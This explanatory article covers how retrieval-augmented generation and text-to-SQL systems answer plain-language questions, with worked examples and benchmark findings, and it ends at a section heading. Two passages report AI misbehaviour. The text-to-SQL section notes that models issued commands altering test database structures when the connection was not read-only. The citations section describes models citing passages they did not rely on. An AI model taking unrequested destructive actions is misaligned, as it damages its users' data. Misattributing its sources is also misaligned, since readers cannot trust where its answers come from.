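# Language models as plain-language interfaces to databases: retrieval, faithfulness, and whether extra capability adds error

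## How a language model answers questions from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in two stages. A search finds relevant text or records in a collection, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. Companies use it so that staff can ask questions about handbooks and contracts in ordinary language, and web search services use it to write an answer alongside the usual links. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term.

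Retrieval lets a language model answer from material that was not in its training data, such as a policy adopted after training ended or a client's private files. Further training on such material requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can damage the model's existing abilities, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. With retrieval, whoever maintains the collection can update the system by replacing a file.

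Suppose that a company's policy document sets parental leave at 18 weeks. The language model behind the company's help desk has picked up from its training data that the legal minimum is 12 weeks. An employee types: "How long is parental leave?" The answer can now come from two places. One is the model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it holds in its weights from training. The other is its context, the text in front of the model when it answers, which includes whatever the search returned. When the two give different answers, researchers speak of a knowledge conflict. (Strictly, a company may grant more than the law requires, so both numbers can be true. They conflict as answers to this employee's question.)

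People who build and study these systems disagree about how capable the language model should be. Some want it to have linguistic competence (command of vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning) and as little else as possible. Others expect a more capable model to read and search better, but the system works the same way in either case.

### Finding the passage

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into passages, because a search needs units of a manageable size. Lewis and colleagues cut each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, which gave 21 million passages. Splitting by a fixed word count is quick, but it can separate text that belongs together. In the handbook, the heading "Parental leave" might end one passage and the sentence "Employees may take 18 weeks" begin the next, so the second passage would not show what kind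 of leave the 18 weeks refers to. Developers reduce this problem by letting neighbouring passages overlap or by cutting at section boundaries. Another remedy, late chunking, runs the whole document through the encoder before computing a vector for each passage, so that each vector reflects some of the surrounding text. Some systems also generate likely questions for each passage and index them with it, so that a user's question can be matched to similar questions as well as to the document's statements.

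A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever, the part of the system that selects passages, compares the question's embedding with the stored ones, usually by taking their inner product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

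Three numbers per text are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the first stands for having a child, the second for time off work and the third for money. The numbers in a real embedding have no readable labels.

| Text | Vector | Inner product with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: how long is parental leave? | (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) | |
| Passage on parental leave | (0.6, 0.8, 0.0) | 0.8×0.6 + 0.6×0.8 + 0.0×0.0 = 0.96 |
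| Passage on paid annual holiday | (0.0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.8×0.0 + 0.6×0.8 + 0.0×0.6 = 0.48 |
| Passage on travel expenses | (0.0, 0.0, 1.0) | 0.8×0.0 + 0.6×0.0 + 0.0×1.0 = 0.00 |

A system that keeps the two highest-scoring passages gives the first two to the model and drops the third. The score measures how closely a passage's subject matches the question, so the figure of 18 weeks did not affect the ranking. A passage on parental leave that gave no length could have scored just as high.

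Keyword search instead scores a passage by how often it contains the words of the question, with more weight on rare words. The standard formula, BM25, needs no neural network and is good at matching exact strings such as form numbers and surnames. It fails on paraphrase. For example, "time off for a new baby" shares no words with "parental leave entitlement". Lewis and colleagues replaced the learned retriever in their system with BM25, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. BM25 did slightly better than the learned retriever on a test of checking factual claims, most of them built around names. Because the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the rankings.

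A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder the shortlist. It processes the question and a candidate passage together, whereas the retriever compared vectors computed separately for each. The reranker can therefore detect that the holiday passage, though close in subject, does not answer the question. It is also much slower because nothing can be computed in advance, so it scores only the few dozen or few hundred candidates that the first search found.

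### From passages to an answer

In the system of 2020 the writing model, BART, had 400 million parameters and read one passage at a time. Lewis and colleagues combined the results in a sum:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ a possible answer and $z$ a passage, and the sum runs over the $k$ highest-ranked passages. The first factor, $p_\eta(z \mid x)$, is the probability that the retriever, with adjustable parameters $\eta$, assigns to passage $z$. It is proportional to the exponential of the inner product above. The second factor, $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, is the probability that the writing model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ given the question and that one passage. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens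 before it. The sign is ≈ because the sum leaves out every passage below the top $k$.

With the two passages kept above, the exponentials are 2.61 and 1.62, so the retriever gives the parental leave passage a probability of 0.62 and the holiday passage 0.38. Suppose the writing model, given the parental leave passage, assigns a probability of 0.9 to "18 weeks" and 0.05 to "12 weeks". The holiday passage has no figure for parental leave, so given that passage the model relies on parametric knowledge from its training and assigns 0.1 to "18 weeks" and 0.6 to "12 weeks". The overall probability is then 0.62×0.9 + 0.38×0.1, or about 0.60, for "18 weeks" and 0.62×0.05 + 0.38×0.6, or about 0.26, for "12 weeks". Nearly all of that 0.26 comes from the holiday passage, even though it doesn't contain the number 12.

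A second version of the formula computes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. This let Lewis and colleagues see how the system combined retrieved text with the model's memory within a single phrase. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the weight on the passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* was high as the title began, then flattened out. The writing model could finish the title without the passage, and BART on its own completed it when given only the opening words.

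Two further measurements show that the system answered mostly from its collection, with a modest contribution from memory. On Natural Questions, it was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas a system that only copied from passages would have scored zero. The other test used 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the Wikipedia copy from the matching year, the system named 70% of the 2016 office-holders and 68% of the 2018 ones. With the copy from the wrong year, it named 12% and 4%, respectively. The system's writing model was tiny by current standards, and these proportions may not hold for a large one.

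Current systems rarely use the sum. By default, according to Tang and colleagues, they leave the model's weights unchanged and paste the passages into its prompt. This works even when the developer can reach the model only through a paid interface. The model receives all the passages at once and can compare them, which BART could not do. But the retriever's scores now determine only which passages go in and in what order, so there is no explicit measure of how much each passage contributed to the answer.

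For the leave question the prompt would hold an instruction, then the numbered passages, then the employee's words. A typical instruction tells the model to answer only from the passages, to cite a passage for each sentence, and to reply that it does not know if the passages fall short. The model then writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole prompt and on the weights. The instruction is more text in the prompt. It makes "18" likelier and "12" less likely, and it does not disconnect anything that the model learned in training. Adding passages is no sure remedy either, because models make poorer use of what stands in the middle of a long prompt. (Where the records are tables, the usual route is text-to-SQL, in which the model translates the question into a database query.)

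### Attaching citations

In most systems, the model writes a passage number at the end of a sentence by the same process that produced the sentence. The number may not record where the sentence came from, although readers take it that way. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on that passage. For example, a model might produce "12 weeks" from its weights and then cite a passage on employment law that happens to contain the same figure. Checking the passage would not reveal that this correct citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations.

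Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control the original lacked. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia questions, one in eleven on a third set, and about 3% of claims on web passages.

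The control mattered most in a variant that planted words in passages the answer already cited for another sentence. The raw rates there ran from 79% to 90%, but the model cited those same passages every time without any planted words. Since Wallat and colleagues reported raw rates, some of their 57% may have nothing to do with the planting. The one-in-seven figure is the rate at which a citation moves when someone has planted words to attract it, in a model of 7 billion parameters. The experiment does not measure how often citations in ordinary use point to a passage that played no part in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that had further training in search, with rewards for correct answers, and those models moved their citations about as often as the model they started from.

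### Searching more than once

Everything so far assumes one search per question. One search is enough for the parental leave question if the handbook is in order, but it works poorly when the answer depends on several documents. The test collection *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) contains 830 deliberately intricate questions and about 100,000 documents. With the complete question as the query, the top five results from BM25 included 1.2% of the documents needed as evidence, and those from the best embedding model included 14.5%.

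Newer systems therefore put the search inside a loop, and the model writes the queries. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, give the procedure in a form that many later systems resemble:

1. The model writes out some reasoning. If it lacks information, it writes a search query between two special markers.
2. The surrounding software detects the closing marker, halts the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text.
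3. The model continues from the longer text, with another query or with an answer between a different pair of markers.
4. The loop ends when an answer appears or when the model has used up a fixed number of actions.

In the handbook example, the first search might return a page that refers parents to "Annex C" for the length of leave. A system that searches only once would have to answer from that page, but a model searching in a loop can then search for Annex C and find that the leave is 18 weeks.

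Jin and colleagues trained their models in this loop by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the reference answer, so a right answer from memory earned as much as one supported by a retrieved passage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 41% higher, in relative terms, than ordinary RAG methods.

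Repeated search also changes how good the retriever has to be. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) paired plain BM25 with recent models on the BrowseComp-Plus questions. The software had separate tools for searching, browsing further down the results and opening a document. With GPT-5.5, the system answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, more than released systems built on vector search. Part of the gain came from better settings. With GPT-5 throughout, tuning BM25, keeping up to 1,000 results per query and adding the browsing tools raised accuracy from 58.3% to 74.6%.

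When a model searches in a loop, the software around it seems to affect accuracy about as much as the choice of retriever. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a tool that finds exact strings and patterns, on 116 questions about long past conversations. When results went straight into the context, grep scored higher in all ten pairings of a model with a piece of agent software. When results went to a file that the model had to open, vector search scored higher in five of the ten. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another. However, the higher-scoring program also began every session with fifteen passages from a vector search, so its grep runs did not rely on keyword search alone.

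*HALT* (2026), a study of stopping rules, notes that most systems leave the model to determine when to end the retrieval loop. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) lists three ways a run can end: the model ends it, the run reaches a limit on searches or steps, or a safeguard against repeated queries stops it. None of these is a calibrated signal that the evidence is sufficient. Hsu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per question, and after 210 seconds their software blocked the tools and prompted the model to answer from what it had. Readers usually cannot tell which kind of ending produced an answer. For example, a run that stopped at an intranet page on statutory rights would give the employee the figure of 12 weeks with a valid citation.

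Repeated searching is slow and can make answers worse. Tang and colleagues cite measurements from a system that sorts questions by difficulty. Answers took 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several. Using several searches on questions that needed only one took nine times as long and lowered the score by 3.7 points.

### What the retriever misses

However well a model reads, it cannot use a passage that never reaches its context. Retrieval can miss a passage because the document is not in the collection, because splitting the document separated a number from its heading, or because the question and the document use different words. It can also miss a passage because the system compresses a text into a single vector.

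Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind. Take $n$ documents, each with a vector of $d$ numbers and length 1. Suppose that for every possible group of $k$ documents there should be some question vector that scores all of the group above all the rest, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$. Two different groups then need question vectors that lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The result is

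$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of groups, which grows very fast. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, each vector must have at least 425 numbers for groups of 100 and at least 3,296 for groups of 1,000. Large search services often store fewer than 1,000 numbers per vector.

A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short documents about what various people like and questions of the form "who likes X". Each question has exactly two right documents. Leading single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their first 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. On a 46-document version that replaced the original words with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and fell below the scores of most of the vector models.

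The theorem is correct, but it explains the LIMIT scores poorly. Weller and colleagues found that 12 numbers per vector are enough for the 46-document version if a computer can choose the vectors freely, yet the models that failed on it used between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers per vector. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the dimension needed for the best possible gap grows only in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$. For small groups, a collection can therefore grow enormously with little increase in vector length.

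In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors of 20 datasets fixed and computed, for each question, a vector that would retrieve the right documents. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents. Encoders that had to produce the vector from the question's wording rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training questions perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. On this evidence, the weak point is the step that turns a question into a vector, and longer vectors would do little to improve it.

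Retrieval improves when the retriever keeps a separate vector for every token and matches the question's tokens one by one. After the same kind of training, a retriever of this type found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some collections, single vectors must be exponentially large, while sets of vectors can stay moderate in size. A model that reads the documents directly avoids this problem. Given all 46 documents of the small LIMIT version and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. Reading every document is not feasible for collections of millions, so rerankers read only the documents that a retriever has already selected.

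A single vector also does a poor job of recording who does what to whom. "Managers approve leave for staff" and "staff approve leave for managers" contain the same words and get nearly the same vector, and adding a "not" may change the vector very little. When a contractor asks a question, a handbook passage that denies the 18 weeks to contractors may therefore rank as high as the passage that grants them to employees. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that training two small encoders on sentences with similar words but different meanings, to teach them the difference, lowered their ordinary retrieval quality by about 9%.

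### Errors of retrieval and errors of writing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only what its context supports, whether or not the context is true. This property of the answer is different from the faithfulness of a citation. Correctness is the answer's agreement with the facts, whatever is in the context. A statement is unsupported if the context does not back it, even if it is true.

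The cases below assume that the company really does grant 18 weeks.

| Passage in the context | Answer | Faithful? | Correct? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, 18 weeks | 18 weeks | Yes | Yes | No fault |
| Current policy, 18 weeks | 12 weeks | No | No | Writing |
| Current policy, 18 weeks | 18 weeks, six more than the law requires | In part | Yes | Writing |
| Old policy, 16 weeks | 16 weeks | Yes | No | Retrieval |
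| Annual holiday only | 12 weeks | No | No | Retrieval, then writing |
| Annual holiday only | 18 weeks | No | Yes | Retrieval, then writing |

The comparison with the law in the third row is true, and many employees would find it useful, but the handbook doesn't support it. Readers can't check it against the handbook, and if the legislature has raised the minimum since the model was trained, the comparison is false and nothing in the context will reveal that. In the fourth row, the model used the passage it was given correctly, and the fault lies with the search or with whoever left the old policy in the collection. The last two rows each contain two faults, because the search returned only the holiday passage and the model answered when it could have declined. The sixth row is the most difficult for testers, because a lucky guess passes any check of the final answer alone.

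Most routine tests look only at the final answer, and Tang and colleagues object that such scores don't distinguish evidence the search missed from evidence the model had but did not use. They describe a better procedure, in which the model answers the same question with no documents, with the retrieved documents, and with documents known to contain the answer. If "18 weeks" appears only under the third condition, the retriever is at fault. If it does not appear even then, the fault is in how the model writes the answer. A tester can also remove the policy passage, or change its 18 to a 20, and check whether the answer changes too.

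Detailed logs also help show where a system fails. Hsu and colleagues recorded separately which documents a search returned anywhere in its results, which ones the model previewed, and which it opened or cited. Searches returned 94.1% of the evidence documents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94.7% with GPT-5.5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. Very little of that 28-point gap can come from what the search engine found. Claude Haiku 4.5 previewed 58.2% of that evidence, compared with 73.6% for GPT-5.5, and the models may also have differed in how many of the answers they already held in their weights.

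## How plain-language questions are answered from tables and other structured data

Companies keep much of their information in tables, such as payroll records and lists of orders. Programs that answer plain-language questions from tables are much older than language models. In 1973 William Woods described LUNAR, which let geologists type English questions about the chemical composition of moon rocks. LUNAR used a hand-written grammar and dictionary to turn each question into a formal query, which it then ran on the data. Current systems work the same way, with a language model in place of the grammar. They usually write the query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, so the task is called text-to-SQL.

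Systems built on hand-written rules worked for one subject at a time. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that they struggled with complex or unfamiliar databases. A language model can attempt a query on any database whose table and column names fit in its prompt.

### From a question to a query

Suppose someone in human resources types, "How many people in Sales took parental leave in 2025?" The company records leave in a table named leave_log.

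| emp_id | code | start_day | weeks | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | PL | 2025-02-03 | 10 | approved |
| 101 | PL | 2025-09-01 | 8 | approved |
| 102 | PL | 2025-05-12 | 18 | approved |
| 103 | PL | 2025-03-10 | 18 | approved |
| 104 | PL | 2025-06-02 | 18 | cancelled |
| 102 | AH | 2025-12-22 | 1 | approved |

A second table, staff, lists employees 101, 102 and 104 in Sales and employee 103 in Support. The right answer is two people, because employee 101 counts once despite splitting the leave into two blocks, and employee 104 cancelled.

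The system first has to find the tables and columns that the question concerns, a step known as schema linking. (A schema is the list of a database's tables and their columns.) For a small database, the developer can put the whole schema in the prompt. For one with hundreds of tables, a retriever selects those likely to be relevant. Even the full schema may lack information the system needs, such as the fact that a company abbreviates parental leave to PL. The system must find that in the stored values or the developer's notes.

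*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case from an institution's records of rooms and courses. A question about the rooms in "Stata building" requires the building's internal key, 32, which appears beside the building's name in a table that the final query does not use. The query must also match the column FCLT_ROOM_KEY with MEET_PLACE, although the database does not declare that the two correspond.

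Next, the model writes the query. Dave and colleagues define the target as

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

where $q$ is the question, $S$ the schema and $\hat{Q}$ the query with the highest probability given both. In practice the model writes SQL one token at a time, like any other text, and produces a likely query without comparing all possible ones. For the question about Sales, a correct query is:

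```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT l.emp_id)
FROM leave_log AS l
JOIN staff AS s ON s.emp_id = l.emp_id
WHERE s.team = 'Sales'
  AND l.code = 'PL'
  AND l.status = 'approved'
  AND l.start_day BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

The JOIN line connects each leave record to the staff list, the conditions after WHERE select the rows, and COUNT(DISTINCT ...) counts each employee once. The database runs the query and returns 2.

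The database connection should be read-only. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, reports that an earlier version of the study lacked this restriction. Models wrote commands that changed the structure of the test databases, the software executed them, and later questions ran against the altered tables.

If a query fails, for example because of a misspelled column name, the database returns an error message. The software adds this message to the prompt and the model tries again. Beskorovainyi measured the benefit on BIRD, the most widely used test collection for text-to-SQL, which has 12,751 pairs of questions and queries over 95 databases. A generated query counts as correct if it returns the same rows as a human-written reference query. Up to two retries raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama models with 7 to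 70 billion parameters. Error messages cannot improve accuracy much further, because most of the remaining wrong queries don't produce any. After the retries, the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model still got 672 questions wrong, and for 640 of them its query ran without error.

Some systems therefore also check the logic of queries that run. In an example from *Reflect-SQL* (2026), the first query divided one count of students by another. Many databases drop the fraction when they divide whole numbers, so 45 divided by 60 comes out as 0. After feedback on the logic, the model rewrote the query to convert the count to a decimal number first and to leave out schools with no enrolment. With this kind of reflection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64.9% to 72.0% on BIRD's development questions, about twice the largest gain that Beskorovainyi found from error messages on the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama models.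 (The models and setups differ, so the comparison is rough.)

Finally, the model receives the question and the result and writes a sentence such as "Two people in Sales took parental leave in 2025." Basic text-to-SQL systems skip this step and display the result. Writing the sentence can introduce new errors. If the model adds "down from last year", the claim is unsupported, because the result contains only one number.

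### What running the query changes

The company could instead store every row of the leave table as a passage and use ordinary RAG. The retriever might then return ten rows, and the model would have to filter and count them itself. If the table has 4,000 leave records, ten are too few to answer the question. With text-to-SQL, the database goes through every row and counts exactly, and the model doesn't process the rows. The model's parametric knowledge also has less influence on the figure. For instance, the legal minimum of 12 weeks could affect the result only if the model wrote 12 into the query.

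The remaining errors are mostly in the query's conditions, as small changes to the query above show.

| Change to the query | Result | What the database counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Employees with approved leave |
| COUNT(*) in place of COUNT(DISTINCT l.emp_id) | 3 | Approved blocks of leave |
| No condition on status | 3 | Employees, including one who cancelled |
| 'PARENTAL' in place of 'PL' | 0 | Nothing, since no row has that code |

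All four queries run without error. An interface that reports "three people" is faithful to the query result in its context but wrong about the company. Someone who sees only the answer wouldn't suspect an error, because three is as plausible as two. The query in the last row misapplies general knowledge. 'PARENTAL' is a sensible guess at how a company might record parental leave, but the user would be told, wrongly, that nobody in Sales took any.

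Some systems generate several queries and keep the most common result. This removes random slips, but in this example two unrelated mistakes both give 3, so 3 would be chosen over the correct result. Beskorovainyi tried voting among five queries with one model. It used about five times as many tokens and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction.

Ambiguity in the question causes further errors. The query above leaves out an employee whose leave began in December 2024 and ran into March, although many people would say that this employee took leave in 2025. Any query must either include or exclude such cases, and the user may never learn which it did. Displaying the query next to the answer helps people who read SQL, but everyone else needs a description in words, which may also be wrong if a language model writes it.

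### Questions that SQL alone cannot answer

Some questions about tables have no equivalent in standard SQL. Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, collected examples from users of the data company Databricks. One user asked which customer reviews of a product were positive, which requires judging the text of each review. Another asked about trends in the "retail" vertical, but the table listed account names without their industries, so the system would need to know which companies are retailers. Retrieving a few rows similar to the question does not answer these questions either, because the answers depend on many rows.

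Biswal and colleagues propose table-augmented generation (TAG), which has three steps:

$$\text{syn}(R) \rightarrow Q, \qquad \text{exec}(Q) \rightarrow T, \qquad \text{gen}(R, T) \rightarrow A$$

Table-augmented generation (TAG) answers a request in three steps. The system turns the user's request $R$ into a query $Q$, the database executes the query and returns a table $T$, and the model writes the answer $A$ from the request and the table. Text-to-SQL is TAG without the last step. RAG also fits this scheme, with a similarity search as the query. TAG adds the option of calling the language model on each row while the query runs.

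One example is a request to summarise the reviews of the highest-grossing romance film that counts as a classic. The database selects the romance films and ranks them by revenue, while the model judges from each title whether the film is a classic. The model then summarises the reviews of the top-ranked classic, *Titanic*. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) tests systems on writing SQL that uses built-in AI functions for steps like these.

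To test the idea, Biswal and colleagues rewrote 80 BIRD questions so that they could not be answered from the tables alone. Half required outside knowledge, such as which Californian schools are in the Bay Area, and half required judgement, such as which three comments on a forum post were the most sarcastic. Every method used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Text-to-SQL got no more than 20% right on any type of question. RAG over individual rows got none right, and adding a reranker produced one correct answer. The TAG pipelines got 55% right.

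However, experts who knew the tables wrote those pipelines by hand, whereas the text-to-SQL model had to write its own queries. The 55% therefore shows how well the last two steps work after a person has done the first, but not that an automatic system could match that result. The percentages also exclude questions that called for a summary, for which Biswal and colleagues compared the answers by reading them. For a question about races at the Sepang circuit, RAG described only some of the races. A system that ran SQL and then had the model write an answer used nothing from the database and relied on what the model had learned in training. The hand-written pipeline covered every race from 1999 to 2017.

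TAG depends on the kind of knowledge that some developers would like to keep out of the model. A model with only linguistic competence could not tell which schools are in the Bay Area. The company could get the same answer by adding a column that marks those schools, and an auditor could check the column. If the model supplies the list from its weights, the database has no record to check it against. But nobody can add a column in advance for every such question, and judging whether a comment is sarcastic takes more than a lookup.

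Other requests need a series of queries in which later queries depend on earlier results. In *From Data Querying to Data Investigations*, Wenz, Chen and Binnig (2026) describe a physician who wants to know which treatment works better for older COVID-19 patients. The system must find which treatments the database contains, compare patients of similar health, and look for evidence against each explanation. Wenz and colleagues say that a single agent with SQL access tends to stop at the first plausible answer. Their prototype uses separate agents to propose explanations, collect evidence and judge it, and it stores each piece of evidence with the query that produced it so that a person can rerun the query.

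Tasks that require interaction have also proved difficult. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another.

### How much the size of the model matters

Beskorovainyi gave each open model the schema, the question and a short hint from BIRD, and scored its first query on all 1,534 development questions.

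| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 7 | 23.7% |
| CodeLlama | 13 | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 | 54.9% |

Larger models did better within every family, but the gains shrank. Qwen2.5-Coder gained 9.4 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters and another 2.9 from 14 to 32 billion. The second gain is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero and the largest model ran on different hardware and software. Training seems to matter at least as much as size. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024, scored 16 points higher than the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which derives from a 2023 model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder matched a Llama more than twice its size.

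Training a model specifically to write SQL narrows the differences further. Beskorovainyi cites Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, which the data company Snowflake trained for this one task with reinforcement learning. It reached 70.1% on the development questions with 14 billion parameters and 70.5% with 32 billion. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* gives scores of about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, two of the strongest general models of mid-2026, though these come from a leaderboard and may rest on different questions. On questions like BIRD's, then, a small model trained for SQL can score close to a very capable general model.

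A small model can also handle the easier questions and leave the rest to a larger one. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a small model writes its query in one pass, and the system calls a slower agent for about half of the questions. On its own, the small model scored 68.0% on BIRD's hidden test. It got 77.2% of the simple questions right but 43.5% of the challenging ones.

Dave and colleagues report that Agentar-Scale-SQL has the strongest published result on BIRD's hidden test, at 81.67%. Google's Gemini-SQL2, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted for SQL, scored 80.04% in June 2026 and took first place, presumably among single models. Google Cloud chose that category for an earlier entry because it excludes systems that combine several models or rerank candidate queries. ChatGPT scored 39.3% in March 2023. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to BIRD's project page,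 *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

The hints explain how a particular database works, for instance that a loan requires the account type "OWNER". The same page shows that ChatGPT's score fell from 39.3% to 26.8% without them, so the model's general knowledge did not make up for the missing information.

### Faulty reference answers

These percentages all depend on the reference queries, many of which are faulty. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) audited 498 of BIRD's development questions and found a problem with 52.8%. An AI agent ran test queries on the databases to flag suspicious cases, and SQL experts made the final decisions. One question concerned enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query used a column that also includes kindergarten. The 52.8% includes ambiguous questions, so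 the share with plainly wrong reference queries is presumably lower.

Jin and Zhu then corrected the errors in a random sample of 100 questions and rescored 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Across all 16, the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). Chance could have affected the results in a sample of 100 questions, but CHESS had evidently lost many points because of faulty questions.

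Differences of two or three points on the uncorrected BIRD questions therefore mean little. These include the difference between 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 1.6 points between Gemini-SQL2 and the overall leader. Bad references are much less likely to explain the 17.6-point gap between the small and the large Llama. BIRD's maintainers have since released a revised development set, which Beskorovainyi did not use.

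### Company databases

BIRD's databases are small, with an average of 6.8 tables and 72.5 columns. Schema linking brought no measurable benefit at that size in Beskorovainyi's tests. The prompts were already short, and a word-matching filter dropped a table the query needed in 12.8% of cases. Llama 3.3 scored 4.2 points lower with this filter. A company's data warehouse may have hundreds of tables, and then the system has to choose among them.

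*Spider 2.0* took its tests from business applications, with databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. An agent using OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview solved 21.3% of the original tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD. By May 2026, the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, had reached 96.70%, according to *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026).

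Some of this progress came from better models. The leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page lists many runs of one standard agent with different models. That agent scored 5.5% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which scores 54.9% on BIRD, and 31.1% with the newer Qwen3-Coder. In *ProSPy* (2026), another agent scored 60.5% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 40.8% with DeepSeek V3.2. More reasoning did not always help, however. The standard agent scored 24.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24.3% with the same model in extended thinking mode.

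Developers also gave systems more information about each database. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes an agent that scored 94.15% using Gemini 3 Pro and a semantic layer, a curated description of what a database's tables and terms mean. The methods it was compared with scored between 2% and 31%, but they had only the raw schemas and used older models, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the layer and how much from the model.

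Scores above 90% on Spider 2.0-Snow do not carry over to other company data. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* reports that three systems that score between 63% and 73% on Spider 2.0-Snow got only 27% to 37% on a new benchmark from the software company DevRev, whose databases have nested structures. Jin and Zhu also found problems in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public reference queries, including one with latitude and longitude in the wrong order. They used the versions from August 2025, and the maintainers updated the queries that October. Many tasks also allow several valid queries with different correct results, as *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* points out, so the maintainers keep revising the scoring.

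BEAVER is the harder test for current systems. Chen and colleagues built it from three private data warehouses, whose contents should not be in any model's training data. They recombined patterns from real query logs into 9,128 questions, which experts checked. The databases average 101.5 tables, and the queries average 317 tokens, compared with 37 on BIRD. In the current version of the study, the best agents using GPT-5.2 answered 10.8% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 30.1% when they were given the right tables, the columns to join, the meanings of terms and a breakdown of each question, so missing information about the database explains a good part of the failures. Even with this help, about 70% of the queries were wrong, often because of mistakes in grouping, ordering or advanced functions. A model with a better command of SQL would have an advantage there.

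### Would templates be enough?

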